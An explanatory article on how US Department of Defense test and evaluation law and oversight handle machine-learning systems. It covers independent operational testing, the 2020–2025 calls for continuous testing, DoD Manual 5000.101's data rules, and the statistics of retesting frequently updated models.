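# Can Pentagon testing keep pace with machine learning?

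## How the Pentagon tests weapons, and what machine learning changes

The US Department of Defense (DoD), called the Department of War in its own recent documents, tests weapons before it buys them in quantity. Test and evaluation (T&E) means running a system to collect evidence and then judging what the evidence shows. By law, the largest programmes may pass a decision point, or gate, only after specified evidence is available. An office outside the programme, led by the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reports on the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

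The Pentagon's testing system developed around vehicles, aircraft and missiles, whose designs mostly settle before full production begins. Systems that use machine learning learn their behaviour from data, and their developers may replace the model inside them every few weeks. Since about 2020, commissions, think tanks, testers and Pentagon leaders have argued over whether testing gates suit such systems. They often merge two questions: how often DoD should test, and how independent of the developer the people judging the results should be. These questions are separate because DoD could test every night and still let the vendor judge the results.

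### Why Congress wanted an outside judge

In 1971 Congress required DoD to start reporting operational test results to it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense then told the military services to assign those tests to field commands independent of both the developers and the eventual users, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Each command answered to its own service chief, so each service still evaluated the weapons it wanted. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to have an office outside the services evaluate the weapons. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, traces the decision to M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and to embarrassing test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. In 1986, after unrealistic survivability tests of the Bradley fighting vehicle, Congress added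 live fire testing to the law. DOT&E took on that work in about 1995, according to *Test and Evaluation* (2024), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense.

Developmental testing takes place during design and checks whether a system meets its technical requirements. Operational testing checks whether the system works for its mission. Section 139 of Title 10, the part of the US Code on the armed forces, defines operational testing as a field test, under realistic conditions, of whether equipment is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users". A targeting aid could meet its accuracy specification but fail operational testing because crews ignore its alerts. Section 4172 adds survivability and lethality tests before full-scale production. To test survivability, testers may fire real or representative munitions at a vehicle in its combat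 configuration. To test lethality, they may fire the new weapon at suitable targets.

### From test plan to production decision

A major programme passes three milestones before its operational test, the test that matters most in law. At Milestone A, the programme office sets out its test strategy in a master plan. Milestone B begins full engineering development, when most developmental testing happens. Milestone C allows production to begin at a low rate, partly to supply units for the operational test, as provided for in Title 10 of the U.S. Code.

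Section 4171 of the U.S. Code governs the next stage, operational testing. Before testing starts, the Director must approve the test plan and its projected funding in writing. The Director also decides how many units the programme buys for testing, and the programme pays for the tests. The contractor's employees may not help conduct the test, except in jobs that DoD plans for them to do in combat, and a contractor that helped develop the system may not help set the evaluation criteria. When testing ends, the Director writes a report giving an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. The Secretary, two under secretaries and the congressional defence committees receive the same report. DoD may decide to go beyond low-rate production only after they receive it.

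The statute requires the Director to deliver a report before the full-rate decision, but the verdict need not be favourable, so DoD may lawfully buy a weapon that the Director has judged ineffective. DOT&E's firmest power is its earlier approval of the test plan. DoD may also send a system into operation before the full-rate decision, in which case the Director reports "as soon as practicable" afterwards. The law is stricter about what counts as a test, and does not accept an assessment that rests only on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents.

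Sending a report to Congress does not guarantee that the public will see it either. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that DOT&E had lost more than half its staff in a 2025 reorganisation and had since removed every public report from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected in writing in August 2026.

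These duties apply to major defense acquisition programmes. According to the Defense Science Board, a programme qualifies if it needs more than $525 million for research, development and testing, or more than $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars. The Director can designate others, and the rule on initial operational testing also covers elements of the missile defence system. Central officials review the testing of programmes on DoD's oversight list, which included about 270 programmes in 2023.

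### Software without a gate

Much military AI is bought as software, which has its own purchasing route. Under the U.S. Code's *Software acquisition pathways*, software bought this way does not count as a major programme, whatever its size, unless a senior acquisition official designates it as one. The law calls for new capabilities at least once a year. It directs the Secretary to "tailor" the role of developmental and operational testing, but does not name any test that must be completed before release. DoD's own instructions partly fill this gap. Under them, DOT&E approves the operational test plans of software programmes on the oversight list and assesses the results. DoD can change both the list and the instructions without Congress.

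Other routes can bypass the full-rate production decision. The U.S. Code provides a "middle tier" for projects meant to take two to five years, and the Defense Science Board notes that prototypes from this tier may go straight into operations. AI can also be added to a system that finished testing long ago. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the Department of the Air Force, gives the example of Project Maven, a Pentagon machine-learning effort. DoD added Maven's capabilities to an Air Force intelligence system that was already fielded, and did so outside the traditional acquisition process.

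In December 2025 Congress loosened the testing requirements further. Section 218 of that year's defence authorisation act, which appears in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, creates an alternative pathway whose programmes need neither a test master plan nor an initial operational test. DOT&E may not require advance approval of their tests, but it gets unrestricted access to raw test data and must evaluate programmes on its oversight list throughout their lives. The services' own test organisations set the test strategy. Companies may submit their own test data, with independent validation "if needed", a looser rule than section 4171's.

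It is debatable which programmes get this treatment. The act's definition covers any acquisition programme "relating to software and covered hardware" that began on or after 18 December 2025, which appears to include nearly all new software. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, reads the section as offering certain programmes access to the pathway without guaranteeing it. The act gave the Secretary 180 days to issue guidance, and senators were already proposing changes by June 2026. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has one section on "improving" the pathway and another that would withhold money until DoD revises how it runs the software route. However the section is read, Congress kept an independent evaluator for programmes on the oversight list but removed the point at which the evaluation could delay them.

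### What learning from data does to a test result

AI poses no new problem for testers when programmers write its rules. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls this "procedural" AI and sets it aside as "just software". In machine learning, developers instead run a model on a large number of examples and adjust its internal numbers, or parameters, to correct wrong outputs until it performs well. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no plain meaning that a tester could inspect.

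Machine learning removes a shortcut that testers have long relied on. If a programmer has written a rule to ignore radar returns slower than 50 knots, a tester can read it, try 49 and 51, and reasonably infer how the system will treat every other speed. A learned model contains no such rule to read, and a small change in the input can alter its output sharply. Success on one set of images is therefore evidence mainly about how the model will perform on similar images. The guidebook concludes that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

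But images in the field may not be "like those". Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. The National Academies committee said fielded models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data, and described a model that mislabels an unfamiliar object, introducing an error into a targeting decision. An enemy can cause the shift with new camouflage, and DoD can cause it by changing a sensor, which alters the data that reach the model. Even though the model hasn't changed, its old test results, while still correct for the conditions tested, no longer describe how well it works in use.

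Conventional weapons have a version of this problem. The Defense Science Board complained that adversaries often improve their forces in the years between a programme's requirements and its operational test. But engineers can often calculate how a missile will perform against a faster target, whereas they have no comparable formula for how a classifier will label a vehicle unlike any in its training set.

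The usual remedy is retraining, which brings the third difficulty, frequent updates. Each update produces another model to test. The National Academies committee described a cycle in which instruments on the fielded system record where the model went wrong and what data it was receiving. Developers then retrain the model, evaluate the new version under both the old and new conditions, and return it to the field.

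Fast releases are not unique to AI. Kessel Run, an Air Force programme that writes software for air operations centres, averaged one programme delivery a week and, across all its applications, one delivery every 3.3 hours. It worked under DOT&E oversight with testers embedded in its teams, but the Board found that it routinely accepted the risk of sending software to operators before formal testing was complete, and fixed the bugs they reported. The risk was tolerable because the code was not safety-critical.

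The National Academies committee and the Defense Science Board differ on how badly these changes undermine the older method. The committee wrote that processes which had served most Air Force weapons for 70 years were not designed for AI "and consequently fail". The Board judged today's processes "generally adequate" for software that recognises major combat vehicles, because the vehicles and sensors change relatively seldom and testers can measure success with familiar metrics. The Board's position is easier to defend because it takes into account how fast a given system has to change.

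### Two meanings of "learning"

People in this debate use "learning system" to mean two things. In one, a developer retrains a model away from the battlefield and releases it as a new version, whose parameters stay fixed until the next release. In the other, the system changes its own parameters while in use, so the system operating in combat is no longer the one testers saw. Testers can hold back a fixed version for as long as they like before it is fielded. With a system that learns in use, they can test the starting point and the limits on its behaviour, but then they have to monitor it.

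The Defense Science Board considered three potential applications of machine learning. Target recognition needs updating only infrequently, and human testers can check each update. Equipment for countering improvised bombs may need new capabilities within days or hours, so the Board wanted automated tests, with a tester reviewing the overall results. In both cases, the software stays fixed between updates. Only the third, an electronic warfare system that adapts to enemy signals faster than people can react, has to learn while in use. For that system, the Board proposed guardrails on inputs and outputs, tested before deployment, and a detector to warn operators when the system receives data unlike its training data.

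The Board did not say how many military systems belong with the electronic warfare case, and it hedged even on whether the capability exists ("to the extent that" it does). The claim that gates cannot work because military AI never stops learning therefore rests on a class of unknown size, possibly very small. Loose vocabulary makes the class look bigger. The Board itself used "continuous learning" for a loop of monitoring and feedback that can just as well produce ordinary versions.

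The National Academies committee expected that forward units with poor data links would need to retrain and retest models in the field. A single release would then become many local versions. Each might still be fixed, but a central test office would have trouble keeping track of them.

### Counting the trials

If each version of a system is fixed, the Pentagon can still require it to pass a test before fielding. The burden of repeating that test for new versions depends on how many trials it takes. Suppose a commander wants 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 90% of the time. If the true rate were exactly 90%, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.9^*n*. Testers need the smallest *n* that brings this chance below 5%. Since 0.9^28 ≈ 0.052 and 0.9^29 ≈ 0.047, they need 29 trials without a failure. If they decide beforehand to tolerate one failure, they need 46. Raising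 the required success rate to 99% takes 299 trials without a failure.

If the developer ships an update every month and each update voids all earlier evidence, the 90% requirement takes 348 trials a year and the 99% requirement takes 3,588. The Air Force's 412th Test Wing flies a little over 1,900 test missions a year, by the National Academies' figures. At one trial per mission, a single system with the 90% requirement would use almost a fifth of them. Even a system with a true success rate of 99% would struggle to pass, with only about a 3% chance of getting through 348 trials without a failure.

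These calculations assume that trials are independent, that conditions are representative and that testers reuse no evidence. Thirty video frames of the same truck from one flight are not thirty independent trials, so testers may need more footage than the calculations suggest. Distribution shift makes conditions less representative, and 29 successes over desert are weak evidence of performance over forest. Assuming no reuse raises the total, perhaps by a lot, but DOT&E does not make that assumption. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes plans to draw on data from contractor tests, developmental tests and operational use. The time and resources each trial needs matter as much as the number of trials. A team can run an image classifier on 299 recorded scenes in minutes, but a trial that needs an aircraft, a crew and a range has to wait in a queue, and section 4171 does not let a major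 weapon programme replace all such trials with simulation.

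## The first calls for continuous testing, 2020 to 2023

If every new model needed hundreds of trials on a range, DoD would have to hold models back or field them untested. Between 2020 and 2023, three groups of outside advisers argued instead for continuous testing, in which testers would start work during development and keep collecting evidence after fielding.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018, made early proposals in its *Second Quarter Recommendations* (July 2020). The commissioners asked DoD for an AI testing framework and for tools to build test beds, partly in simulation. They also wanted test beds for commercial AI products that might serve military missions. Laboratories working with DoD, rather than the vendors, would evaluate those products.

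### Testing as a way to go faster

Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz made a fuller argument in *Building Trust Through Testing*, published on 5 October 2020. Flournoy, a former Pentagon under secretary for policy, ran WestExec, the advisory firm that released the report. Chefitz worked there, and Haines had been deputy director of the CIA. The report drew attention partly because some people expected Flournoy to become Secretary of Defense if Joe Biden won that November's election.

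Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hosted the launch panel the next day but did not write the report. Open Philanthropy funded it through a $540,000 contract, awarded in February 2020 under its programme on risks from advanced AI (*WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems*).

The authors drew partly on interviews with officials at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's main AI office and later part of the CDAO. They concluded that DoD's established testing system was poorly suited to machine learning. CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development* lists the difficulties they named: models are brittle, suitable data are hard to get, and AI has to work inside complicated larger systems. Flournoy added that adversaries would try to poison the data or make a system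 malfunction, so DoD should pay for red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker.

Their recommendations were mostly about organisation and money. They wanted a testing framework for machine learning that matched the amount of testing to the risk, and more research with industry and universities. They also asked Congress for new budget authority to buy testing tools from private companies, because existing rules were too inflexible. They proposed a new team in the Office of the Secretary of Defense to coordinate the work. According to CSET's *Former national security leaders want DOD to work more collaboratively*, reposted from the trade outlet FedScoop, the team would report to the Deputy Secretary's office and include members from across the services.

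The central claim, as CSET summarised it, was that a robust testing system increases trust in AI and so speeds up its deployment. A commander who doubts a targeting aid will leave it switched off, even if the programme office delivered it quickly.

Jane Pinelis, who led testing at the JAIC and had earlier done so for Project Maven, told the launch audience that some people in DoD feared the reverse, that testing could be a "bottleneck". Flournoy shared the concern, and warned that the United States could lose its technical lead if it failed to balance thorough testing against speed. Both accounts could be right about different programmes. Better evidence brings a finished system into use sooner when operators have been refusing to use it, but more trials add to the delay when a system still needs time on a test range. The panellists gave opinions about which problem DoD had, but no figures.

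The trust argument also depends on who runs the tests. A good result should persuade a sceptical operator only if the system could have failed the test, and operators have reason to discount results from an office whose budget depends on them. The proposed team would have been independent of any single programme, which helps, but it would have spent most of its time researching testing methods and only some of it assessing particular models.

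### "Justified confidence"

NSCAI delivered its final report in March 2021. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Other members included senior figures from Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, all of which sell computing services. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* noted that the Microsoft and Google commissioners abstained from chapters 2 and 11 over perceived conflicts of interest. They did not abstain from chapter 7, on testing, although its plans for digital test environments rely on the infrastructure upgrades in chapter 2.

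The Commission relied on hundreds of discussions with experts and officials for evidence, as NSCAI's *Final Report* describes. The testing chapter, summarised in NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, takes its main idea from an international standard for systems and software engineering, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence". People need those grounds before they depend on a system, and the more they depend on it, the stronger the grounds must be. By this definition, a squad that trusts a drone because it has flown well all week has confidence, but whether that confidence is justified depends on whether the week's conditions resembled the mission's. The same low error rate could give people strong enough grounds to depend on a model that sorts maintenance records but not on one that picks targets.

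The term caught on. In September 2022 the National Academies' board on Army research held a three-day workshop on it, published as *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023).

The standard requires grounds for confidence in a system before anyone depends on it, which is close to the reasoning behind a gate. Monitoring after fielding cannot replace this requirement, because it can only show whether the grounds still hold. The Commission asked how much confidence in the machine "is enough confidence" in given circumstances, but left the answer to the people who would use the AI.

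The commissioners wrote that the testing of older systems was "not sufficient" to provide this assurance and that "an entirely new type of TEVV will be needed". When the National Academies quoted the passage two years later, their version called the older methods "inefficient", which is a different problem. If a test yields good evidence but takes too long or costs too much, more frequent testing with better tools might fix it. But if the test is insufficient, important questions stay open however often testers repeat it.

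The Commission then mostly recommended extending existing practice, which was less radical than "entirely new" suggests. It conceded that researchers had "less science" to explain why, when and how AI systems fail, and asked the government to pay for more research.

### The recommendations and what became of them

The Commission wanted DoD to build a framework and a culture that "integrates continuous testing". This meant testing during design, before use, and again when circumstances changed. Each system's documentation would cover its training data, the test methods used, and when a new setting required retesting or retraining.

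DoD adopted the language of continuous testing fairly quickly. In its April implementation plan, DOT&E (2023) stressed continuous evaluation of AI and other systems "designed to change over time", and it turned the idea into formal rules in a 2024 manual. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), describes its approach as a move away from "event-based, serial" testing. Practice seems to have lagged behind, since the Defense Science Board was still calling for a "strategic shift" to continuous testing in August 2024.

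Shared tools are the clearest success. The Commission had asked DoD to make testing tools more readily available, and by February 2024 the CDAO had a set of them, called the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists software that divides data into training and test sets without bias across subgroups, and software that uses a model's predictions to find examples that people may have mislabelled. Another tool alters images to check whether the model still performs well, and another turns test results into PowerPoint slides. The JAIC was already working on testing problems in 2020, so the Commission may not deserve the credit. The tools help with tests on recorded data, but not with trials on a range.

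DoD has made less visible progress on test ranges. The Commission asked for new or updated "live, virtual, and constructive" ranges. Live testing uses real people and equipment, virtual testing puts real people in simulators, and constructive testing simulates both. Such ranges could include digital twins, software replicas of physical systems that let a team try thousands of situations before a flight test. In its report for fiscal year 2025, DOT&E still asked for more open-air range space and better links between ranges. But it wanted them for hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons as well as unmanned systems, so the shortage is not mainly an AI problem.

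The Commission also told DoD to restructure how it writes requirements. A requirement to "detect vehicles with 95% accuracy" cannot be tested until someone specifies the vehicles, the weather and the sensor, and decides whether a missed tank counts the same as a false alarm. DoD scrapped its joint requirements process in August 2025, but it did so to speed up acquisition in general.

The Commission wanted developers to build in instruments that record how a model performs in use. Components would check incoming data and outgoing results, and the larger system would contain errors when something looked wrong. Agencies and oversight bodies had complained that they could not see into their own systems, and vendors wanted to know what instruments the government would require. The Commission warned that new sensors and monitoring links could also give foreign spies a way in. Monitoring therefore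 needs its own security testing.

The Commission asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, to provide and regularly update standards, performance metrics and tools. In January 2023, NIST published an AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had ordered before the Commission finished its report. The framework is voluntary. It helps organisations manage risk but does not set a score that a targeting model must reach.

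NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* also called for speed. It concluded that the United States "must act now to field AI systems" and called for AI to be in wide use across national security by 2025. FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* treated speed as the report's main message. The Commission reconciled speed with testing much as Flournoy and her co-authors had, arguing that if AI routinely failed, leaders would not adopt it, operators would not use it and Congress would not fund it.

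That explains the motives but not the timetable. Four years is little time to build ranges, rewrite requirements and develop a missing science of AI failure, and the chapter on testing does not cover whether to extend the deadline or cut the testing if the work was unfinished by 2025. A service chief who wanted to field a half-tested model and a tester who objected could therefore both cite the report.

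### The Air Force study

In September 2023, the National Academies' *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023) announced the Air Force study already mentioned. The study's committee of outside experts said that the Air Force was in the early stages of adopting modern AI and lacked the capacity and digital infrastructure to develop or test it, but was no further behind than most other organisations.

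The committee objected to the Air Force's separation of developmental and operational testing into distinct phases. A model retrained after its first deployment has to go back through technical checks while its users are still learning what it can do. The committee wanted testing to be "built in and ongoing" throughout a system's life. Federal News Network reported that this would require more money to simulate how algorithms behave on unfamiliar data, new ways to collect and curate data for testers, closer study of how people work with AI, and a workforce able to do all of it.

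The most concrete finding in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) was that "no single person" below the Secretary or the chiefs of the Air and Space Forces could impose the required changes across the department. The Air Force had already made the commander of the 96th Operations Group its chief of AI test and operations. The committee welcomed the step but judged that the post lacked the power to make changes on that scale. It recommended that the Secretary delegate the necessary authority to a testing champion, either a general or a civilian of similar rank. The finding is better supported than most claims in the debate, because anyone can check it against the service's own delegations of power.

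Carmakers offer one model for continuous testing. The National Academies committee examined how companies test autonomous vehicles, chatbots and recommendation engines, but cautioned that DoD systems are more complex, consequential and heavily regulated than commercial ones. Chefitz had also recommended private-sector methods at the 2020 launch, including simulation and standards for safety-critical systems, though CSET added in its account that the military may not want to repeat the accidents that self-driving cars have had.

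The military can copy a carmaker's software and its habit of logging failures, but it will still have much less relevant experience to log. A self-driving car company can collect data every day on the streets where its cars will operate, while the Air Force cannot collect combat data from a war that has not started. Its future opponent also has every reason to make the first day of fighting unlike the exercises. Ashley Llorens, who led work on intelligent systems at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, told the CSET panel that autonomous systems can be hard to test safely even on a peacetime range, because testers must first work out which failsafes to build in.

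### Gates, judges and evidence

The three groups wanted more evidence between the decision points and after the last one, but none proposed abolishing gates or DOT&E. Their proposals don't support removing the test before fielding, and the phrase "justified confidence" suggests keeping it.

They said less about who should judge the results. The Commission came closest, asking for audits, reporting requirements and a review mechanism for the most sensitive or high-risk systems. The Air Force committee's proposed champion would have had more authority than the existing chief of AI testing, which would have helped get testing funded and organised. But the champion would still have answered to the leaders of a service that wanted the technology, so the Air Force would have needed an outside judge even if it had followed the committee's advice in full.

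The three reports are also weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, had founded CSET, which hosted the WestExec launch, and the Air Force committee quoted the Commission's diagnosis in its own. Their agreement shows what a fairly small circle of specialists believed, though their views deserve weight because many of them had run the programmes in question. Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI or other software that needs constant updating. He also said nobody in the world was better at testing than the US military services.

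The technical part of their case is strong, since researchers had measured the brittleness of learned models many times outside the military. The institutional part rests on interviews, briefings and experience. None of the groups counted how many military AI projects testing had delayed, or compared the field failures of models tested continuously with those of models tested once. The Air Force committee documented slow adoption, but slow testing is only one possible cause. Operators' distrust of the software, or a shortage of data or engineers, would also slow adoption.

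## The Pentagon's testers write rules for machine learning, 2024 and 2025

In August 2024 the Defense Science Board warned that testing tied rigidly to programme milestones "will be unsuccessful" for AI in fast-changing conditions. The Board thought the same process adequate for slow-changing target recognition, so its complaint was mainly about systems that need updates within days or faster. It wanted testing to begin before an acquisition programme formally exists and to continue through training and operations, when units learn much about what a weapon can do. It also proposed that fielded systems report data on their own performance, which DoD would collect in a repository for developers to use.

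Congress had asked the Board to consider reorganising oversight, so it compared the existing structure with having a single testing director and with moving DOT&E's work to the research and engineering office. It recommended keeping the existing structure. Developmental testers have to work closely with a programme while operational testers grade the result, and the Board thought none of the reorganisations would make testing faster.

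Four months later DOT&E issued rules for AI in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024 along with a parent instruction and four other testing manuals. The manual applies to every purchasing route, including the one for software, and requires operational testing to "keep pace with the development cadence of the AI model" and to continue after fielding.

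### What the manual leaves out

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labelled by people, such as photographs marked "tank" or "truck". It excludes reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a score), generative AI (which produces text, images or code) and unspecified "other advanced types of AI". DOT&E intended to update the manual once test procedures for these had matured.

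A major weapon programme that includes a chatbot or a learned autopilot still needs an operational test under section 4171, but because the manual excludes those systems, its testers have no AI-specific procedure to follow. The manual may also exclude the electronic warfare system that the Board used as its hardest case, if that system adapts by reinforcement learning.

DOT&E does not seem to have revised or withdrawn the manual since. In July 2026, 19 months after the exclusions took effect, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* still listed the manual under its original date, with no change number.

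### Four sets of data

The manual sorts a model's data by purpose and by who may see it.

| Dataset | Purpose | Does the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from it | Yes |
| Validation | Developers check the learning and tune the model's settings | Yes |
| Test | Developers and testers measure the finished model on the same items | Yes |
| Independent test | Testers judge how the model would perform in operations | No |

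The independent test dataset must not share any items with the other three datasets. It has to represent operational conditions and include examples unlike the training data, and it should allow for faulty inputs. It may include synthetic images. The service's operational test organisation withholds the data with help from a "trusted agent", whom the programme manager and the testers appoint together.

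Withholding the test data stops a developer from training a model on it. But banning shared items does not fully separate the training and test sets, because two drone images taken a second apart count as different items even if they show the same truck on the same road. To keep the sets properly separate, testers would have to divide the data by flight or location.

Frequent updates also leak information about the hidden test data, because the developer learns a little about it from each score testers report. After a dozen updates tested on the same images, a developer could have tuned the model to suit them without seeing any of them. The manual calls for the independent dataset to grow over time, but unless new images arrive about as fast as new models, the data become less independent with each test.

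### One update under the rules

Suppose a surveillance drone carries an image-recognition model that marks armoured vehicles for an operator, and an opponent starts covering its vehicles with a new kind of netting. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers must "enable timely detection of data drift", so monitoring software might compare incoming images with the training data and alert the unit when they differ. The programme manager's plan for the fielded system must also include criteria that trigger a new operational test. One criterion might be that more than 5% of images are unlike the training data, but the manual doesn't specify a number.

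The developer retrains the model on pictures of netted vehicles. Retraining is partly random, so two runs on the same pictures can produce different models, and testers have to examine the one that will fly. The testers and the developer score that model on the shared test set. The testers then run it on the independent set, to which they should have added pictures of netted vehicles that the developer has never seen.

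At this stage the testers check the model by itself for accuracy, bias, instability and weakness to attack. The manual requires some testing of the model but makes its list of checks optional. Checks on the whole system are compulsory, and testers must evaluate the model inside the drone's hardware and software, together with its operators. Shrinking a model to fit a small onboard computer can change its outputs, and an accurate model can still mislead a crew that is short of time. Testers also ask whether operators can predict what the system will do, whether they notice when it goes wrong, and what a mistake would cause. Missing a tank and marking a bus as a tank are each one error, but they could have very different results.

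The test plan must identify how performance is changing and relate this to earlier tests. For example, the new model might find netted tanks but have become worse at finding bare ones. Regression tests, which rerun old cases on the new version, can catch this, and under the manual, testers should automate them as far as possible.

If the new version still performs badly in the field, testers are supposed to have helped provide a way to return to the previous version or a safer mode. In this case, the previous version can't detect vehicles under netting, so reverting to it would limit the damage but leave the unit with its original problem.

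The programme manager has a good deal of influence over this process and writes the criteria for retesting. DOT&E approves the test strategy for programmes on the oversight list, so it can object to the criteria. For other programmes, the services are responsible for the check. An office that wants to release updates quickly has a reason to set a high threshold for retesting. Under the manual, the monitoring plan goes in the test master plan or an equivalent strategy. The alternative pathway of December 2025 requires no master plan, so the services' test organisations would have to include the monitoring plan in their own strategies.

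### Counting old trials at a discount

The manual tells testers to make the most of "all relevant data", including data from contractor and developmental tests. It does not set a rule for how much weight to give trials of an earlier version of a model when evaluating the current one.

Testers can do this calculation with Bayesian statistics. They start with a "prior", a mathematical statement of what they believe before the new test, and update it with the new results. In one version, the power prior, they raise the likelihood of the old results to a power between 0 and 1. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) explains that the old data get no weight at 0 and full weight at 1.

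As calculated earlier, 95% confidence in a 90% success rate requires 29 trials without a failure. If the true rate is *p*, the likelihood of that result is *p*^29. Halving the weight of that evidence gives (*p*^29)^0.5 = *p*^14.5, so the 29 old trials count as 14.5 and the testers need about 15 new ones, again without a failure. (The exact number depends on the starting assumption. If testers begin by treating every success rate as equally likely, they need 13.) If the system is updated monthly and each update halves the weight of all earlier trials, the year's total falls from 348 trials to 194, with 29 for the first version and 15 for each of the next 11.

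The saving depends on the weight of one half, so it matters who chose that weight and why. DOT&E's guidance note *Bayesian Methods* bases the weight on how relevant the old data are. It requires the test plan to explain how the analysis will use old data, and it rules out priors so strong that the new test could hardly change the answer. Sieck and Kolsti (2022), in *Bayesian Methods in Test and Evaluation*, advise that a statistician and an expert on the system develop the prior together. Everyone represented on the test team should agree to it before seeing the new results, so that nobody can adjust the weight to get a pass. When DOT&E reviews the test plan for a programme on the oversight list, it can refuse a weight it finds too generous.

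Reusing old test results misleads testers when the new model is worse than the old one. Suppose the drone's retrained model has a true success rate of only 80%. It would have about a 0.15% chance of getting through 29 trials without a failure, but a 3.5% chance of getting through 15. A model with a true rate of exactly 90% would pass 15 trials about 21% of the time, compared with 5% for 29 trials, so the shorter test gives 95% confidence only if the old results are as relevant to the new model as testers assumed.

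Replacing a truck's engine leaves its brakes unchanged, but retraining a neural network can alter every parameter, which makes the weight given to earlier test data hard to justify. The method's best worked examples come from hardware. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), sponsored by DOT&E, compared several Bayesian approaches using reliability data from Stryker armoured vehicles. The researchers found that combining developmental and operational data helped, provided that testers could justify their assumptions. They recommended lowering the weight when the system or its surroundings change. For AI, they described the methods only as promising.

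Sieck and Kolsti recommend repeating the analysis with a prior that contains almost no information. In the drone example, the 15 new trials alone support 95% confidence in a success rate of only about 82%, compared with 90% when the old trials are included. If the two analyses lead to different decisions, they write, the team can conclude that it has not collected enough data and either run more trials or knowingly accept the risk. Applied strictly, this check would cancel the saving in trials, so a commander who wants fewer trials has to accept some risk that the old evidence no longer applies.

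### Early testers and a dogfight

In February 2025, the Pentagon's developmental testing office published a guidebook that advises programmes to involve testers from the start of model development. It also recommends supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematics to check whether a system stays within stated limits. The office's web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the tools and methods for assessing AI as "still emerging".

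A case from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, supports involving people early. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, an AI agent decisively beat a highly skilled fighter pilot in a simulator, according to the Belfer Center (2025). Researchers later put dogfighting software in a real aircraft with a test pilot who could switch it off. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said in April 2025 that the novel manoeuvres that had excited people in simulation made pilots shut the software off, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

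Wallin's account doesn't establish whether the pilots were right. The manoeuvres may have been dangerous in a real aircraft, or sound but unfamiliar. The simulator had measured whether the software could win, and the flights also tested whether a person would let it try. The manual requires checks on operators and hardware that address this gap, but it excludes reinforcement learning, the method used to train AlphaDogfight's winning agent.

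In CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (March 2025), Wallin recommended placing operators with developers early in a programme and making it easier for operators to understand why a system acts as it does, even where unexplained tactics perform better. He said testers, operators and programme offices should keep revising their measures of success together, because a model's technical score may not match its value on a mission. He also asked DoD to turn broad principles such as "equitability" into something testers can measure.

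Other recommendations would make testing lighter. Wallin wanted DoD to identify AI systems by the features that make them hard to test, because a broad definition of AI would also cover older, well-understood software. He also wanted safety rules for test ranges to reflect that a crash of an uncrewed aircraft puts different people at risk than a crash of a crewed one. At the launch, he said that a personnel system that uses AI should face very different tests from a weapon, and he worried about DoD "getting bogged down in process".

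Shanahan, the former JAIC director, warned at the same event that if fear of losing to China pushes DoD to field AI as fast as possible, units will discover in battle that their systems don't work as intended. But he also expected wartime updates "in hours and days, not months and years", which is too fast for every model to return to a central test facility. He suggested that combat units might have their own qualified AI testers, perhaps with a special patch like the one Top Gun graduates wear.

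Shanahan's idea would solve the problem of distance but make testers somewhat less independent. Unlike staff at the services' test commands, a tester inside a combat unit works for the weapon's users, and would have to tell a commander under fire when a badly wanted update isn't ready. The unit could preserve some independence by running a fixed set of tests written by an outside office.

An update to one system can also disrupt another. In a follow-up report CNAS (2025) released in May, Wallin argued that autonomous systems from different vendors must be programmed in advance to coordinate, because they lack the human intuition and communication that help crewed systems work together. A retest rule that covers one drone at a time would miss a new version that works well alone but disrupts the drone beside it.

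### Data rights, tools and staff

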